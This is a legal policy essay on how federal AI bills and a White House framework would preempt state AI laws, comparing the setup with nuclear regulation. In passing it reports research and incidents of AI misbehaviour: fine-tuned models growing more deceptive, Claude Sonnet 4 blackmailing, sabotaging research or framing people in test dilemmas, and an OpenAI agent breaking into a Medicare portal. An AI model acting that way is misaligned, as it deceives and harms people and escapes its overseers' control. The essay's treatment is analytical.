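The case for a legal line between hazards depends partly on which behaviors fine-tuning changes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured the change in eight kinds of misbehavior separately, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Behavior on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least, with an average shift of no more than 0.18 in any model. The most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, shifted by 0.18 on weapons and 0.64 on deception. Gemma-4-31B, a newer model that changed little overall, shifted by 0.43 on deception but not at all on weapons. Qwen3.8-27B, another new model, barely changed on anything, possibly because its design is unusual and the fine-tuning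 method reached less of it.

The deception figures make the change look a little larger than it is. The models already gave deceptive answers on 46 to 70 percent of this test before the fine-tuning, and the scale measures the increase as a share of the answers that were not yet deceptive. If a model starts at 50 percent, a shift of 0.43 means a rise of about 21 percentage points, which is still a large change from training on another subject.

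These results suggest that weapons safeguards are fairly well insulated from mistakes in other training, while honesty isn't. But the researchers deliberately trained models to behave badly, whereas a state consumer law would normally push developers to train for better behavior. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct advice did not become broadly misaligned. The experiments show that carelessness about a consumer harm could create a wider safety problem, but not that obeying a consumer law would.

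### How far good training spreads

Good behavior can spread as well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime to achieve a goal in fictional dilemmas. The model initially did one of these things 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned well about ethics lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1 percent.

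The team then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. No AI in these conversations had the chance to blackmail anyone. This training still reduced misbehavior in the fictional test dilemmas about as much as training on the larger set of similar dilemmas had, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior, whereas the improvement from training on similar dilemmas had not carried over to separate audits.

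A state consumer law might cover advice to users. If a state required chatbots to give careful advice, and a developer complied by training on conversations like these, the training might also make its models less likely to sabotage people's work, which bears on loss of control and so on catastrophic-risk safety. That benefit would not necessarily protect the state's law under Judge Karas's reading of the nuclear test, which concerns decisions about safety. A side effect that nobody at the company considered is hardly a decision, but a careful developer would retest its model after the change, and its response to the results would be a decision about safety.

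Other evidence suggests that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often has only local effects. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The bad documents made the model behave worse in closely related settings, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference.

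This makes work harder for safety researchers, who can't train a model on every situation it will meet, but it helps anyone trying to keep two bodies of regulation apart, because a change aimed at one harm is more likely to affect only that harm. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some direct support. In the study, AI agents developed training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), one failure at a time. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the model's general capability. That should encourage a developer who has to fix one problem for one regulator, although a model's other safeguards can change even when its capability doesn't.

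The most obvious kind of training that Kutasov and colleagues tried also generalized poorly, so they disagree with Lindsey less than it first appears. They succeeded with training that explained why some actions were better than others, or that described Claude's character in detail. Earlier training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had previously been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A judge therefore could not safely assume that a state rule would affect two companies' models in the same way.

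### Which safeguards a state could affect alone

Safeguards against biological weapons are the easiest to separate from the rest. Developers can keep much of the relevant knowledge out of the training data, and in experiments by Domingues and colleagues, bad training on other subjects had relatively little effect on answers to weapons questions. A developer that claims a state fraud law weakened its protection against pathogens should therefore have to show how this happened in its own model. A state that wants to regulate coaching on pathogens can't rely on this evidence, because its rule and the federal one would govern the same safeguard. A state law requiring chatbots to answer medical questions fully could also conflict directly with a federal rule.

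Many protections for children and people in crisis are separable because companies can put them in the product. Age checks and crisis-line notices don't require retraining, though making a model less flattering probably does. A legislature worried about preemption would have good reason to require the notice and leave the model's character alone, even if that did less for a lonely teenager. (Lawyers dispute whether a state may impose a rule that developers can meet only by retraining.)

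Cyber safeguards can be separated from most other protections, but they can't be separated from one another. A company can use filters and accounts to give a vetted security engineer more help than an anonymous user. But engineers and attackers use the same skills, so a company would need much the same filters to comply with a state rule against helping petty criminals as with a federal rule against helping saboteurs. State computer-crime laws don't raise this problem, because prosecuting a hacker doesn't require a company to change its model.

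Honesty is the clearest case of a safeguard that serves both consumer protection and catastrophic-risk safety. Consumer agencies want models that don't mislead customers, and safety regulators want the same models not to mislead their developers. If federal law reserved catastrophic-risk safety to the federal government, a state could still punish a company for lying about its product, and the company could usually comply by changing what it tells people. But a state order to retrain a frontier model for honesty would be hard to separate from catastrophic-risk safety, even if the state only wanted to protect customers.

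It is unknown how separable the safeguards against loss of control are. The advice experiment suggests that ordinary consumer training could affect this risk, while Lindsey's experience suggests that it often wouldn't. None of these researchers trained a frontier model to comply with a consumer law and measured its catastrophic risks before and after, which is the experiment a judge would most want to see. Without it, a preemption case might depend on who has to prove the effect. The developer would have the model and the test results, but the state might not.

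## Drawing the line by stage of development or by regulatory task

Sorting laws by the harm they address works poorly when one safeguard prevents both small harms and catastrophic ones. Congress could instead divide authority by stage of development, with the federal government regulating what a company does before it releases a model and the states regulating everything afterward. Or it could divide authority by regulatory task, reserving particular tasks, such as requiring audits, to the federal government and leaving the rest to the states. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan tried the first approach in GAAIA, their June 2026 draft, and the second in the FRONTIER Act that July.

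### A line at the model's release

The U.S. House of Representatives' GAAIA draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The clause doesn't mention catastrophic risk, so it would displace a state rule on how developers train models whether the legislature was worried about pathogens or cheating on homework. The draft's auditing program would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

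"Development" covers what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing training goals, adjusting the weights and judging whether the model is safe enough to release. Deployment means making the model available for use, copying or combination with other software. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their laws on anything that happens "upon or after" deployment, including the sale and use of products built on the model. They would also keep every common-law remedy, so the Raines' lawsuit could go ahead even if it blamed the way OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. A jury could punish conduct that the state legislature had no power to regulate, as in the Silkwood case.

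This line is attractive because a judge can look up a release date, and nobody has to estimate whether a model might cause more than 50 deaths or decide whether 600 thefts are a single incident.

But developers keep training their models after release. GAAIA defines a model as a set of parameter values. Read literally, this means that a company that changes those values has made a new model, which it is "developing" until it releases the update. For example, a state could have ordered OpenAI to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o it released in April 2025, because withdrawal comes after deployment. But an order to retrain it would have concerned the development of the next version, which GAAIA would reserve to the federal government. For a user in distress, the two orders would have had nearly the same effect.

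Models that a company uses only internally are harder still, because GAAIA defines "deploy" twice. Under its federal safety rules, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. The definition in the preemption section doesn't mention a third party. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was working inside the company. Under the preemption definition, OpenAI had arguably deployed the underlying model as soon as its staff could use it, so a state could have regulated what the agent did, even though OpenAI might not have deployed the model under the federal safety rules. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

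### Laws that only retraining can satisfy

Most of the argument over GAAIA's clause concerns state laws that nominally regulate deployment but that a company can obey only by changing how it trains a model. Bullock expects courts to strike down many of these laws. He likes the draft's federal safety rules but thinks its preemption is broad enough to make the whole draft harmful as written.

GAAIA's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute. Bullock places it somewhere between two wordings that courts already know. A clause that displaced laws "relating to" AI would cover any law with a connection to the subject. The federal anti-spam statute displaces a state law only if it "expressly regulates" commercial email, so a judge can mostly rely on the state law's text. Bullock infers that a judge applying GAAIA would look at how a state law functions, as courts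 have done under several other federal statutes, to stop legislatures from avoiding preemption through clever drafting.

His main example is a case about pigs. In 2008 the Humane Society released an undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and shocking cows that were too sick to walk. California then barred slaughterhouses from buying or receiving animals that can't walk, butchering them or selling their meat, and required slaughterhouses to euthanize them at once. Federal rules let a slaughterhouse hold a pig that couldn't walk and, if an inspector approved, sell its meat. The federal meat inspection statute also prohibits states from adding their own requirements for a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations".

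Kagan (2012), in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the federal statute preempted California's rules for pigs. The ban on selling the meat was the rule most likely to survive, because states may usually regulate what slaughterhouses sell. But Kagan concluded that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to run their operations as California wanted. If it survived, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed.

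The same reasoning would stop a state from banning the sale of models unless developers train them as the state prescribes. Bullock goes further and thinks GAAIA would probably preempt any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing their development practices, even if the law is framed as regulating deployment.

That further step is less well supported. The meat statute's clause covers every additional or different requirement, even if it is compatible with federal law, and Bullock admits that the clauses in his precedents are broader than GAAIA's. California's sales ban also helped enforce other provisions that directly regulated what slaughterhouses did with the animals. Kagan distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which work "at a remove" from the slaughterhouse because no horses arrive there, though she didn't decide whether those bans were valid.

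A more recent pork case went the other way. Massachusetts forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in stalls too small for them to turn around in, wherever the farm is. A group of out-of-state farmers and the slaughterhouse they own relied on *National Meat* to challenge the law. Gelpí (2025), in *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the meat statute didn't preempt it, because it bans a sale and does not regulate how a slaughterhouse operates. The companies had complained that they would have to find compliant pigs and pay more for them. The docket, the Supreme Court's *No. 25-1047* (2026), records that the justices declined to review the decision on June 30, 2026, although Justices Alito and Kavanaugh would have heard the case. (Declining review doesn't mean that the other justices agreed with the ruling.)

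Bullock describes the animals in *National Meat* as inhumanely raised pigs, but that case was about pigs that couldn't walk. The Massachusetts case was the one about inhumanely raised pigs, and the state won it.

The Massachusetts ruling may still help states less than it seems to. The ban influenced how farmers raise pigs, which Congress had left to the states. Under GAAIA, Congress would have reserved the equivalent stage, the production of the model. If a state banned the sale of chatbots trained on dangerous biology, it would be dictating the contents of the training data, and *National Meat* would be the closer precedent. A ban on chatbots that flatter people in distress would instead specify a result. The company could try a filter, new hidden instructions or retraining. If something short of retraining worked, the state would have a good argument that it was regulating a product.

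GAAIA's findings also slightly favor the states. They describe the clause's purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and a law that happens to affect training doesn't obviously target it.

### Models and the systems built on them

In reply to Bullock, the blog post *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* accepts that he may be right about the precedents but objects that he keeps writing about "AI development" when the draft preempts only regulation of AI *model* development. GAAIA defines a model as the weights. Chatbots, hiring tools and other products are systems that incorporate a model, and the draft leaves them to the states. The post estimates that companies release dozens of significant new frontier models a year, while people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems, probably millions. Even a court that judged state laws by their function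 would therefore find few that regulate model development.

The missing word matters because state laws usually distinguish companies that build AI software from those that use it, and call the builders "developers". A firm that rents access to someone else's model and turns it into a hiring tool is a developer in that sense. Under GAAIA, the same firm would be working with a model that someone had already deployed, so a state could regulate what the firm does.

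But the post makes model development sound rarer than it would be under the draft. GAAIA's preemption clause covers "any" model, with no computing threshold, and the draft's definition of a model includes any set of weights calculated by machine learning from training data. A bank that trains a small model on its own loan records would be a developer, and so would a start-up that spends $500 fine-tuning a free model on old job applications, since the draft expressly treats fine-tuners as developers of the resulting model. The weights are most of the product in tools like these, and state laws on automated decisions are written for the companies that build them.

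*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* doubts that a law would "specifically" regulate model development merely because companies could comply only by retraining their models. It also doubts that many such laws exist, because companies can comply through account settings, filters, hidden instructions, parental controls and human review. Many chatbot operators have never trained a model, so they would have to use one of these methods. Bullock claims only that GAAIA might preempt the state chatbot laws, so he and the paper disagree less on this point than their tone suggests.

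Whether a company can comply without retraining depends partly on how strict the law is. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, and the best available filter catches 97 of every 100 bad answers. If regulators accept three misses in 100, an operator can buy the filter and leave the weights alone. If the legislature later allows only one miss in 1,000, the operator may have to retrain the model or get its supplier to do so. On Bullock's test, the state would then be regulating development, although it had changed only the permitted miss rate. A year later, a better filter could make the law a regulation of deployment again. A judge can look up when a company released a model, but would need expert witnesses to decide what the company could have achieved without retraining.

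### Three tasks in the FRONTIER Act

Bullock would have accepted a narrower trade, in which Congress displaced state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks and replaced them with strong federal rules on the same subjects. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in July, comes close to this. (Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the version before Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in place.) The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

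- *Transparency*, meaning the disclosure of a developer's policies on catastrophic risks, of its test results on those risks, and of other facts about a model that relate to them.
- *Outside auditing*, meaning any assessment of how a developer manages catastrophic risks by someone other than the developer. This includes any certificate or approval that a state might require before release.
- *Incident reporting*, meaning reports to a government about safety or security incidents, such as the theft of weights, loss of control or the failure of a safeguard.

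The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the section matches preemption to the functions the Act would occupy, and names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. A lawyer can usually recognize an audit or a duty to publish something, so nobody has to work out whether a company could have complied by using a filter.

However, the list covers telling people about safeguards, having them checked and reporting when they fail, but surprisingly not requiring them in the first place. If a state ordered developers to make their models refuse to coach anyone on pathogens, Section 9 would not block the order, because it isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Section 9 would only stop the state from making developers publish how they prevent such coaching. A developer could still argue that the order conflicted with the federal scheme, and it might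 well win, but it would have to prove the conflict because the clause on state laws wouldn't cover the case.

The task test also depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The areas of transparency and auditing include only duties that concern catastrophic risks, so a judge would have to classify the risk as well as the duty. Suppose a state required developers to publish tests of whether their models help people poison a household. Poisoning a household would harm too few people to count as a catastrophe, but developers test for help with poisons in general, and the same results would show whether the model could help someone poison a stadium. The bill displaces state requirements to disclose a model's capabilities where the disclosure "relates to" assessing or reducing catastrophic risks. By Bullock's account, a phrase like that covers anything connected to the subject. The state would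 therefore probably lose, even though its legislators meant to address household poisonings.

States could apparently still require safety frameworks and audits from developers whose models fall below the computing threshold, because only a frontier model can, by definition, pose a catastrophic risk. The most capable models would then be subject to a single set of transparency rules, while weaker ones might be subject to a different set in each state.

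Incident reporting is broader than the other two areas. The bill includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not require a frontier model or any connection to a catastrophe. A company that trains its own chatbot could argue that the yearly count of crisis referrals required by California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is a report of safety incidents. The bill preserves laws that protect minors from AI, but many of the users counted will be adults. The argument is weak, since a referral usually means that the chatbot did what it should. A state requirement to report harmful answers given to adults would be harder to defend.

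The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean duties that a state enacts after the federal statute, or duties that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors can't have intended the first reading, because they named SB 53 as a target and it is already in force. Under the second, a state duty identical to a federal one isn't new, so California might keep enforcing the parts of SB 53 that Congress had copied.

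The bill also brings back the stage test through a savings clause. The clause lets states regulate how businesses and individuals use AI systems, including through consumer, civil rights and privacy laws, provided they impose no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". Strictly, this condition matters only for laws in the three reserved areas, because no other law needs the clause's protection. But whenever a state consumer law required retraining, a developer would cite the condition as evidence that Congress wanted states to stay out of model development altogether. If a judge agreed, much of GAAIA's clause would return by implication, without its three-year limit.

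### Six state laws under both tests

The table shows how the tests apply to five AI laws and a general fraud statute. Bullock gives the functional reading of GAAIA, and the reply to him gives the model-only reading. Neither discusses fraud statutes, which the draft preserves as laws of general applicability.

| State law | GAAIA, functional reading | GAAIA, model-only reading | FRONTIER Act, July text |
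|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier safety) | Displaced | Displaced | Mostly displaced |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Displaced | Partly displaced | Mostly survives |
| Colorado SB 189 (automated decisions) | Displaced | Mostly survives | Survives |
| Texas TRAIGA (prohibited AI systems) | Development bans displaced | Survives | Survives |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Uncertain | Survives | Survives |
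| General fraud statute | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The tests give the same result for SB 53 and for the fraud statute, but different results for most of the cases between them. The result for SB 53 is a little less certain than the table suggests, because some of its duties apply when a developer releases a model or later, such as reporting an incident involving a model already in use. GAAIA preserves state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, so California could argue that GAAIA preserves those duties. The FRONTIER Act would displace them, because its preemption does not depend on when a reportable incident happens. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, since they concern how a company treats its employees.

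SB 53 also contains a small preemption clause, which stops California's cities and counties from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The clause's scope is defined by type of harm, the method that GAAIA abandoned. A city could still pass an ordinance on chatbots in its schools, but it could not require frontier developers with offices there to file a safety plan.

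AB 2013 requires developers to document their training data. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* concedes that parts of the law arguably regulate model development. Under the FRONTIER Act, the question is whether a disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A list of licensed news archives clearly doesn't, but a description of the biology papers a developer removed from its training data might, because filtering that data can be a safeguard against weapons.

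The disagreement is widest over Colorado's SB 189. The law puts duties on developers of technology that processes personal data to help make consequential decisions about people, and on developers of its components. Bullock thinks GAAIA would almost certainly preempt it. According to the reply, most of those developers don't build models. That is probably true of firms that rent a large language model, but much less true of firms that train their own scoring tools. A court might therefore let Colorado enforce the same duty against one vendor but not another, depending on which had trained its own model. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because SB 189 doesn't address catastrophic risk.

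TRAIGA forbids, among other things, developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. The reply is that Texas doesn't enforce the law against model development, because its attorney general can't seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. That doesn't seem to follow. If someone fine-tunes an image model for this purpose and then releases it, Texas has to wait for the release, but the act it punishes can still be the fine-tuning. A court would be very reluctant to protect that person, and could rely on GAAIA's exceptions for general criminal law and for the distribution of AI products. The FRONTIER Act is safer for Texas because it expressly preserves laws protecting minors from AI.

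Idaho's law applies to operators, those who offer a conversational AI service to the public. They must make certain disclosures, have a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts and protect minors. According to *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, the law also provides that a model's developer isn't liable when another company operates the chatbot and breaks the rules. This is good evidence that Idaho didn't intend to regulate model development. But the provision doesn't cover a company that operates a chatbot on a model it trained itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Such companies have the most users.

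On Bullock's reading, the FRONTIER Act would leave much more state law in force than GAAIA would, but the difference would be much smaller if the reply to him is right.

### The White House framework

Before either bill appeared, the Trump administration had proposed a line that combines several tests. In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. States would keep generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control over their own use of AI and over zoning for data centers, much as they kept land-use decisions about nuclear plants.

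Two further limits concern what happens after deployment. States could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, and they could not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The first limit would probably block the hypothetical ban on replacing workers with frontier models, since employers may lawfully replace people with older machines. GAAIA would probably allow that ban as a regulation of use, and the ban falls outside the FRONTIER Act's three tasks. The second limit would protect a developer when a criminal uses its model to run scams. It is less clear whether a state could penalize the developer for its own failure to install a scam filter.

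The framework would displace state rules on development without proposing comparable federal ones. The White House wants national security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, but it opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI. If Congress followed this advice exactly, nobody would require developers to write a safety framework or report an escaped model. Congress would also face the constitutional difficulty that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe, because it would bar states from regulating a field without regulating that field itself.

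### Emergency orders and the grounds for acting

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers raise a question that the Supreme Court also faced in *Pacific Gas*, about the government's reasons for a restriction. Under section 8 of the U.S. House's July text, emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would apply if the risk was a substantial part of the official's reason, even if there were others. A restriction that broke the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

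This would prevent a repeat of the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, but only if catastrophic risk was the reason for them. The Secretary could have issued a similar order under section 8, which allows restrictions on particular categories of people, such as foreign nationals. Unless the danger was too urgent, Anthropic would have received notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would also have received a decision within 30 days of asking for a hearing. If officials had instead said they wanted to deny a useful technology to foreign intelligence services, section 8 would not have applied, and Anthropic would have had none of these protections. The public would have lost access to the model in either case.

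Officials would therefore have a reason to avoid the words "catastrophic risk". They would also have more freedom to act against smaller dangers than larger ones. If they thought a model might help criminals do $400 million of damage, the risk would be too small for section 8 and they could use any other statute that applied, but if they expected $2 billion of damage, they would have to follow section 8's procedure.

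Section 8 restrains only the federal government, so a state that suspended a frontier model because of a catastrophic risk would not violate it. Nor is a suspension alone one of the three tasks in section 9. The model's developer would have to argue that Congress, which put so many conditions on the Secretary's power to suspend models, could not have meant to let states do the same without those conditions. That argument is strong, but Congress could have made it unnecessary by adding a sentence to the bill.

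If a developer challenged a federal restriction, a judge would have to decide why officials had imposed it. In *Pacific Gas*, the Supreme Court could rely on a committee report and the text of a statute. An official who restricts a model in a hurry may leave only a short letter, and the evidence that the official acted because of catastrophic risk may be classified.

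## Where the nuclear analogy fails as a legal template

Congress could try to avoid such disputes by copying the division of power in nuclear law, which judges already know. But that division depended on several features of nuclear power that general-purpose AI mostly lacks.

### Who compares AI with nuclear power

People often compare AI to nuclear technology, but for different purposes. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligent AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs around the world. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes copying nuclear insurance for AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite nuclear power as a field where Congress thought federal expertise essential. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* presents nuclear power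 as a warning, because the industry froze when fearful states began to regulate it. Fu and Phillips-Robins also mention the opposite complaint, that the federal regulator slowed innovation more than safety required.

None of these works argues that Congress should preempt the field of AI safety because it preempted the field of nuclear safety. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) comes closest. In it, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic praise the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 for putting a commercial technology under centralized federal oversight, and they want a similarly centralized and clear system for AI. But a central regulator doesn't have to be the only one. The nuclear system was also less centralized than their praise suggests, since states still decided "questions of need, reliability, cost, and other related State concerns", according to a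 Supreme Court opinion quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*.

Writers who argue directly for displacing state AI safety laws have used other arguments. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, point out that Americans don't need different electrical outlets or phone standards in different states. They would preempt state regulation of models and let states regulate the uses of AI, but they concede that the line between the two isn't always clear and that some state rules on uses would probably be preempted too. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog relies on national security and economic stability. The case for federal control of frontier models can therefore be made without the nuclear analogy. The analogy matters more for predicting how courts would apply a statute modeled on nuclear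 law.

For nuclear weapons, no analogy may be necessary, because the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI models. Under the Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, conclude that a model's explanation of how to build a bomb could violate the Act, and that published weights might be secret if people could extract such information from them. They think the Act may already preempt state rules on what models reveal about nuclear weapons, partly on the ground that it has no savings clause. The Act does have one, section 274(k), but it concerns radiation hazards, not secrets.

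Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is also weak. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right. Even if Zhang and Henderson are correct, the Act would cover only a small part of catastrophic risk, and no equivalent secrecy rule covers pathogens.

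### A licensed plant and a file of numbers

Every commercial reactor needs an NRC license for a particular plant at a particular site, so judges have a record of what the federal government has approved. In the Indian Point case, Judge Karas could compare New York's ban on discharges with the discharges that federal regulators accept. A plant also stays in one place, and Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant.

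The NRC can shut down a reactor without leaving copies of it running elsewhere, but an AI model is a file of numbers that can be copied. A developer may train it in one state, run copies in several others and let customers adjust it for their own purposes. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and change them, so Ball and Rozenshtein think licensing such models makes little sense. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop distributing a dangerous model, but the order would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

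Congress could create a license for AI. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which they say would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Someone would still have to decide how long an approval lasts as the model changes. Reactor owners face a similar problem, and NRC rules let them make minor changes without prior approval.

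Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a new transparency report before deploying a model that had undergone a "substantial modification". But the bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is *deployed*, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Retraining can change a model's behavior without changing how the company offers it, as it did when an update made GPT-4o more flattering. Such an update might not require a new report unless the regulator treated the result as a new model.

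### Radiation dose and computing power

Scientists still argue about how harmful very small doses of radiation are, but they agree on how to measure a dose. This agreement allowed judges to apply the phrase "radiation hazards". A regulator can also add up the doses a person receives from a plant's releases to air and water and compare the total with one limit.

The routes to AI catastrophe have no common unit of measurement. Helping someone make a pathogen and escaping a developer's control are different problems, and a test for one gives little information about the other. The statutes use computing power to decide which models to cover, since anyone with the training records can count the operations. But computing power measures the effort put into a model rather than how dangerous the model is. A millirem of the same radiation will be no more harmful in 2030 than it is now, whereas developers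 keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of capability each year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth as many. The new model would be as dangerous as the old one but would no longer count as a frontier model. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the federal regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the bill directs that official to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account.

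Raising the threshold would also let states regulate more models. If the Under Secretary raised it to 10^27, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would stop being a frontier model. States could then require safety frameworks and audits for it, although the model had not changed. Nuclear regulators can also transfer authority to the states, but they do so through agreements that a governor has to sign.

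### A technology that states already regulate

When Congress opened up the federal monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954, states had no reactor safety rules for federal law to displace, so the Supreme Court could later treat nuclear safety as federal by default.

Private companies developed general-purpose AI without needing federal permission, and states started to legislate early. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy that 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024. Of those states, 22 prohibited using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other sexual images without consent, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. An exclusive federal field would take away power that states already have. Because judges presume in favor of state law, any gap in the statute creating that field would favor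 the states.

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that preemption has made the most sense after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. In September 2025 they saw no such conflict over frontier models. Three states have since enacted frontier laws, which give developers more state law to follow but add little conflict, because their definitions of catastrophic risk are nearly identical.

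### *Murphy* and the need for federal rules

In 1992 Congress prohibited states from authorizing sports betting, without making the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey legalized it anyway, and in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down the federal law. The Court held that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private actors. The 1992 law instead gave orders to state legislatures, which the Constitution doesn't let Congress do.

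Fu and Phillips-Robins base their view that preemption needs a federal scheme on *Murphy*, but the opinion is a little more permissive. The Court treated the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as valid preemption, although Congress was removing federal rules at the time. It reasoned that the ban on state rules about fares gave airlines a right to set their own fares, subject only to federal law. Congress might similarly try to give AI developers a right to train models free of state regulation, even if federal regulation were light.

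But that would be express preemption, and a court would enforce it only as far as its wording went. An argument for field preemption would have to rest on thorough federal regulation. Nuclear companies could point to licenses, detailed safety rules, resident inspectors and an agency that had existed for eight years before Congress allowed private reactors.

At first, AI developers would have much less federal safety regulation to point to than nuclear operators do. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers at least a year to publish their first one. The clause on state law has no such delay. California, New York and Illinois could therefore lose some of their rules months before the federal replacements took effect.

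The bill would also leave a permanent gap for smaller frontier developers. They would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the duty to write a safety framework applies only to a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A company that trained a frontier model after spending $800 million would have no federal duty to write a framework, and states could not impose one, because the clause on state law protects AI developers of every size.

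Federal agencies would also need the staff to do the work. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for national security risks, but in 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the United States was still far from matching Britain's AI Security Institute. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers of a proposed federal framework warn that a requirement to assess models is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release.

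The White House has meanwhile acted on its own. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. This is federal supervision, but it would be weak evidence in a field preemption case because field preemption depends on what Congress intended.

### Electricity and answers

Few people have any contact with a nuclear plant except through its electricity, which is the same as a dam's and carries nothing radioactive. A state can therefore regulate the price and sale of that electricity without affecting radiation safety.

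An AI model's output can itself be the hazard. The same weights produce its answer to a chemistry student and its advice to a poisoner, and the same filters check both. A state rule on what chatbots may tell customers therefore applies to the same output that a federal safety regulator would want to control. Disputes such as the disability claim at a Minnesota nuclear plant were exceptions in nuclear law, but similar disputes would be routine with AI, because fraud, hacking and bad advice to teenagers all involve what a model writes or does for its users.

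### Adequate protection and anticipated benefits

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find that a plant will provide "adequate protection" for the public's health and safety. In 1985 the NRC issued a rule on when it would demand safety improvements at existing plants, and the rule seemed to let cost influence what counted as adequate. A federal appeals court struck it down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The court held that the NRC must set the level of adequate protection without regard to cost, but may weigh cost when considering improvements beyond that level. The NRC rewrote the rule to comply, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

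If a nuclear plant needs a $30 million repair for adequate protection, the owner must pay for it or stop running the plant, even if the plant barely makes a profit. If the plant is already adequately safe, the NRC can ask whether a further improvement is worth $30 million.

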